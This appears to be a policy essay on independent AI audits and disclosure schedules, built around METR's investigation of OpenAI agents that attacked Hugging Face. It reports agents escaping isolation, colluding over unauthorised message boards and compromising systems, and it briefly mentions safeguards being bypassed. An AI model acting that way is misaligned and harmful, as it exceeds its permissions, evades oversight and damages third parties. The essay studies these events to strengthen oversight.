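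Access has improved since then. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) notes that the arrangement raises questions about independent oversight.

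In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of four organisations to assess it from the inside. But he argued that its agreements with them fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

One of the four, Apollo Research, had argued for this sort of access before it signed. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or disprove them and report the results publicly. Ajeya Cotra would rather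 have evaluators look for dangers that nobody has made a claim about, but this approach also depends on their freedom to publish.

Apollo stands to gain from more work for evaluators. The companies still choose who evaluates them, so an auditor who hopes to be invited back may soften a report without being asked. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

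### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR has been unusually open about that pressure. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

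The result, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how roughly 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI published its own report the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the evaluators' is 91.

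OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms of the work. It used that right in several ways:

- It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning. METR had used more than 100 in its private report to OpenAI, so it paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases.
- It removed some figures about the length of the records.
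- It removed part of one agent's name.

OpenAI gave intellectual property as the reason for all three. The limit on extracts is the easiest to defend, because competitors can train their own models on another model's reasoning, and METR's paraphrases kept the meaning. The reason for withholding the agent's name is less clear, since an outsider can't tell what a competitor would learn from it. But METR stated on the first page that, apart from cuts it had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, so a reader who trusts METR doesn't need to worry about the name.

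Readers missed more because of what METR did not investigate. It agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had broken into its systems, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July. It had said elsewhere that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May and went on compromising its systems after 13 July, but METR looked into neither.

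Readers know about these gaps because METR listed the seven questions and the subjects it had left out. No redaction notice would have revealed the gaps, so an auditor should always be free to publish its terms.

METR also depended on OpenAI for its data. It couldn't search the company's systems directly or run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had also shut off from its own researchers. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of agents at work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 records from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR estimated that it had then seen a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

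OpenAI deserves credit for sharing the extra data. But the investigators got it because the company agreed to a third visit, and another company might have let the draft stand.

OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes. In a footnote, METR admits it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested legally requiring companies to accept such investigations after serious incidents. Investigators with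 a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### A test that kept both sides' secrets

Google found a technical way around some of these arguments. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. Both first approved the code that would run the test. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted weights then went into a protected part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and mark the answers.

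This arrangement prevents Google from training the model on the test questions and AVERI from leaking the model's weights, because neither has access to the other's material. But AVERI gave its report to Google confidentially, and neither published a safety score for Gemini, which shows that even an excellent test may not inform the public.

### When a government loses access

In September 2026, Anthropic for the first time released a model without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports British fears that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

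Two weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

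The White House soon reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 12 October that companies could again give Britain early access. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the interruption lasted 17 days. They warn that the institute can't take its access for granted, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

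The loss could have mattered even over 17 days, because the institute had found a way past GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards within hours. A second government can also catch problems that the first misses or chooses not to mention.

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, while Britain's AI Security Institute can only ask for it. A company that reserves information for "the government" should therefore name the agency and say whether that agency can demand the information. Larch should also publish which governments tested each model and when they received it, so that people can notice if one is missing without relying on a leak to a newspaper.

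### A disclosure schedule for Larch

Larch can settle most of these arguments in advance by deciding who will see each part of a review and when. In the schedule below, which is for Larch 3, "widest audience" means the largest group that ever sees an item, and the delay starts on the day the chief executive decides, even if the decision is to shelve the model.

| Item | Widest audience | Delay in days | Reason |
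|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Public | 0 | Outsiders can notice when Larch skips one |
| The threshold and the 70% warning mark | Public | 0 | Critics can object that the mark is too high |
| Who decides, and on whose advice | Public | 0 | Knowing this helps nobody pass a test |
| Changes to the rules, with a redline | Public | 14 before they take effect | Critics can respond before Larch uses the new rule |
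| The 200 questions and the model's answers | Auditor | 0 | Attackers could learn from them, and so could future models |
| The score on each test | Public | 0 | An attacker can't do anything with "74%" |
| The safeguards in outline, and how long staff tested them | Public | 0 | Readers can judge whether three days was enough |
| Working methods for getting past the filter | Regulator | 3 | Anyone could use them until Larch fixes the filter |
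| Exceptions to the rules | Public | 0 | The verdict is misleading without them |
| The vote, without names | Public | 30 | Readers can see whether the decision was close |
| The objection, in summary | Public | 30 | The dissenter has time to correct the summary |
| The auditor's report | Public | 60 | Larch has time to request cuts, which the auditor marks |
| Reviewers' own notes and early drafts | Internal files | None | People can try out ideas and drop them |

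The auditor can see everything above the last row from the first day. The standing rules are already public before a review begins, so their delay of zero means only that Larch leaves them up.

Only the auditor gets the questions, because every extra copy could leak. The regulator doesn't need them routinely if it can read the auditor's verdict on them and demand the questions themselves when something looks wrong. It also needs the methods for getting past the filter, so it can warn other companies, whose filters may have the same weakness.

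The 30-day delay in publishing the vote is the most debatable entry. The four people who backed the launch may speak more freely if the result isn't published right away. But if the fifth reviewer was right about the filter, the public would wait a month to learn of the problem. Larch could shorten the delay to a week, or publish the objection immediately whenever it concerns a danger to people outside the company. Leaving out the names won't fully protect the dissenter in such a small group, so Larch would also need a firm rule against retaliation.

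Larch should review the two confidential rows once a year, and if it wants to extend the secrecy, it should tell the auditor why.

### How to spot a bad schedule

A company can publish a schedule that looks much like Larch's and reveals very little. Suppose a competitor called Alder publishes the statements on the left:

| Alder's schedule | What is wrong with it | What Larch would write |
|---|---|---|
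| "We have removed some results for security and commercial reasons." | Readers can't tell which reason applies to which cut | "We cut two lines here. They describe a way past the filter." |
| "Senior leadership reviews the evidence." | Nobody in particular is responsible | "The chief executive decides, on the advice of five reviewers." |
| "An independent firm audits our reviews and reports to the board." | The auditor can't publish | "The auditor publishes its report within 60 days. We can't change its conclusions." |
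| "We will share further details when appropriate." | Alder can wait for ever | "We will publish the vote in 30 days." |

Alder's statements may all be true. It may have an honest auditor and a careful board, and some of its cuts may be necessary. But outsiders would read the same four sentences if the auditor had found something terrible.

Readers can test any schedule by following one bad result through it. Suppose testers find that the filter on a new model fails one time in five. At Larch, the public sees the failure rate on the day of the decision, the regulator has the methods three days later, and within two months the auditor can say publicly that Larch should have waited. At Alder, the board hears about the result, but the schedule doesn't require anyone to tell the public.
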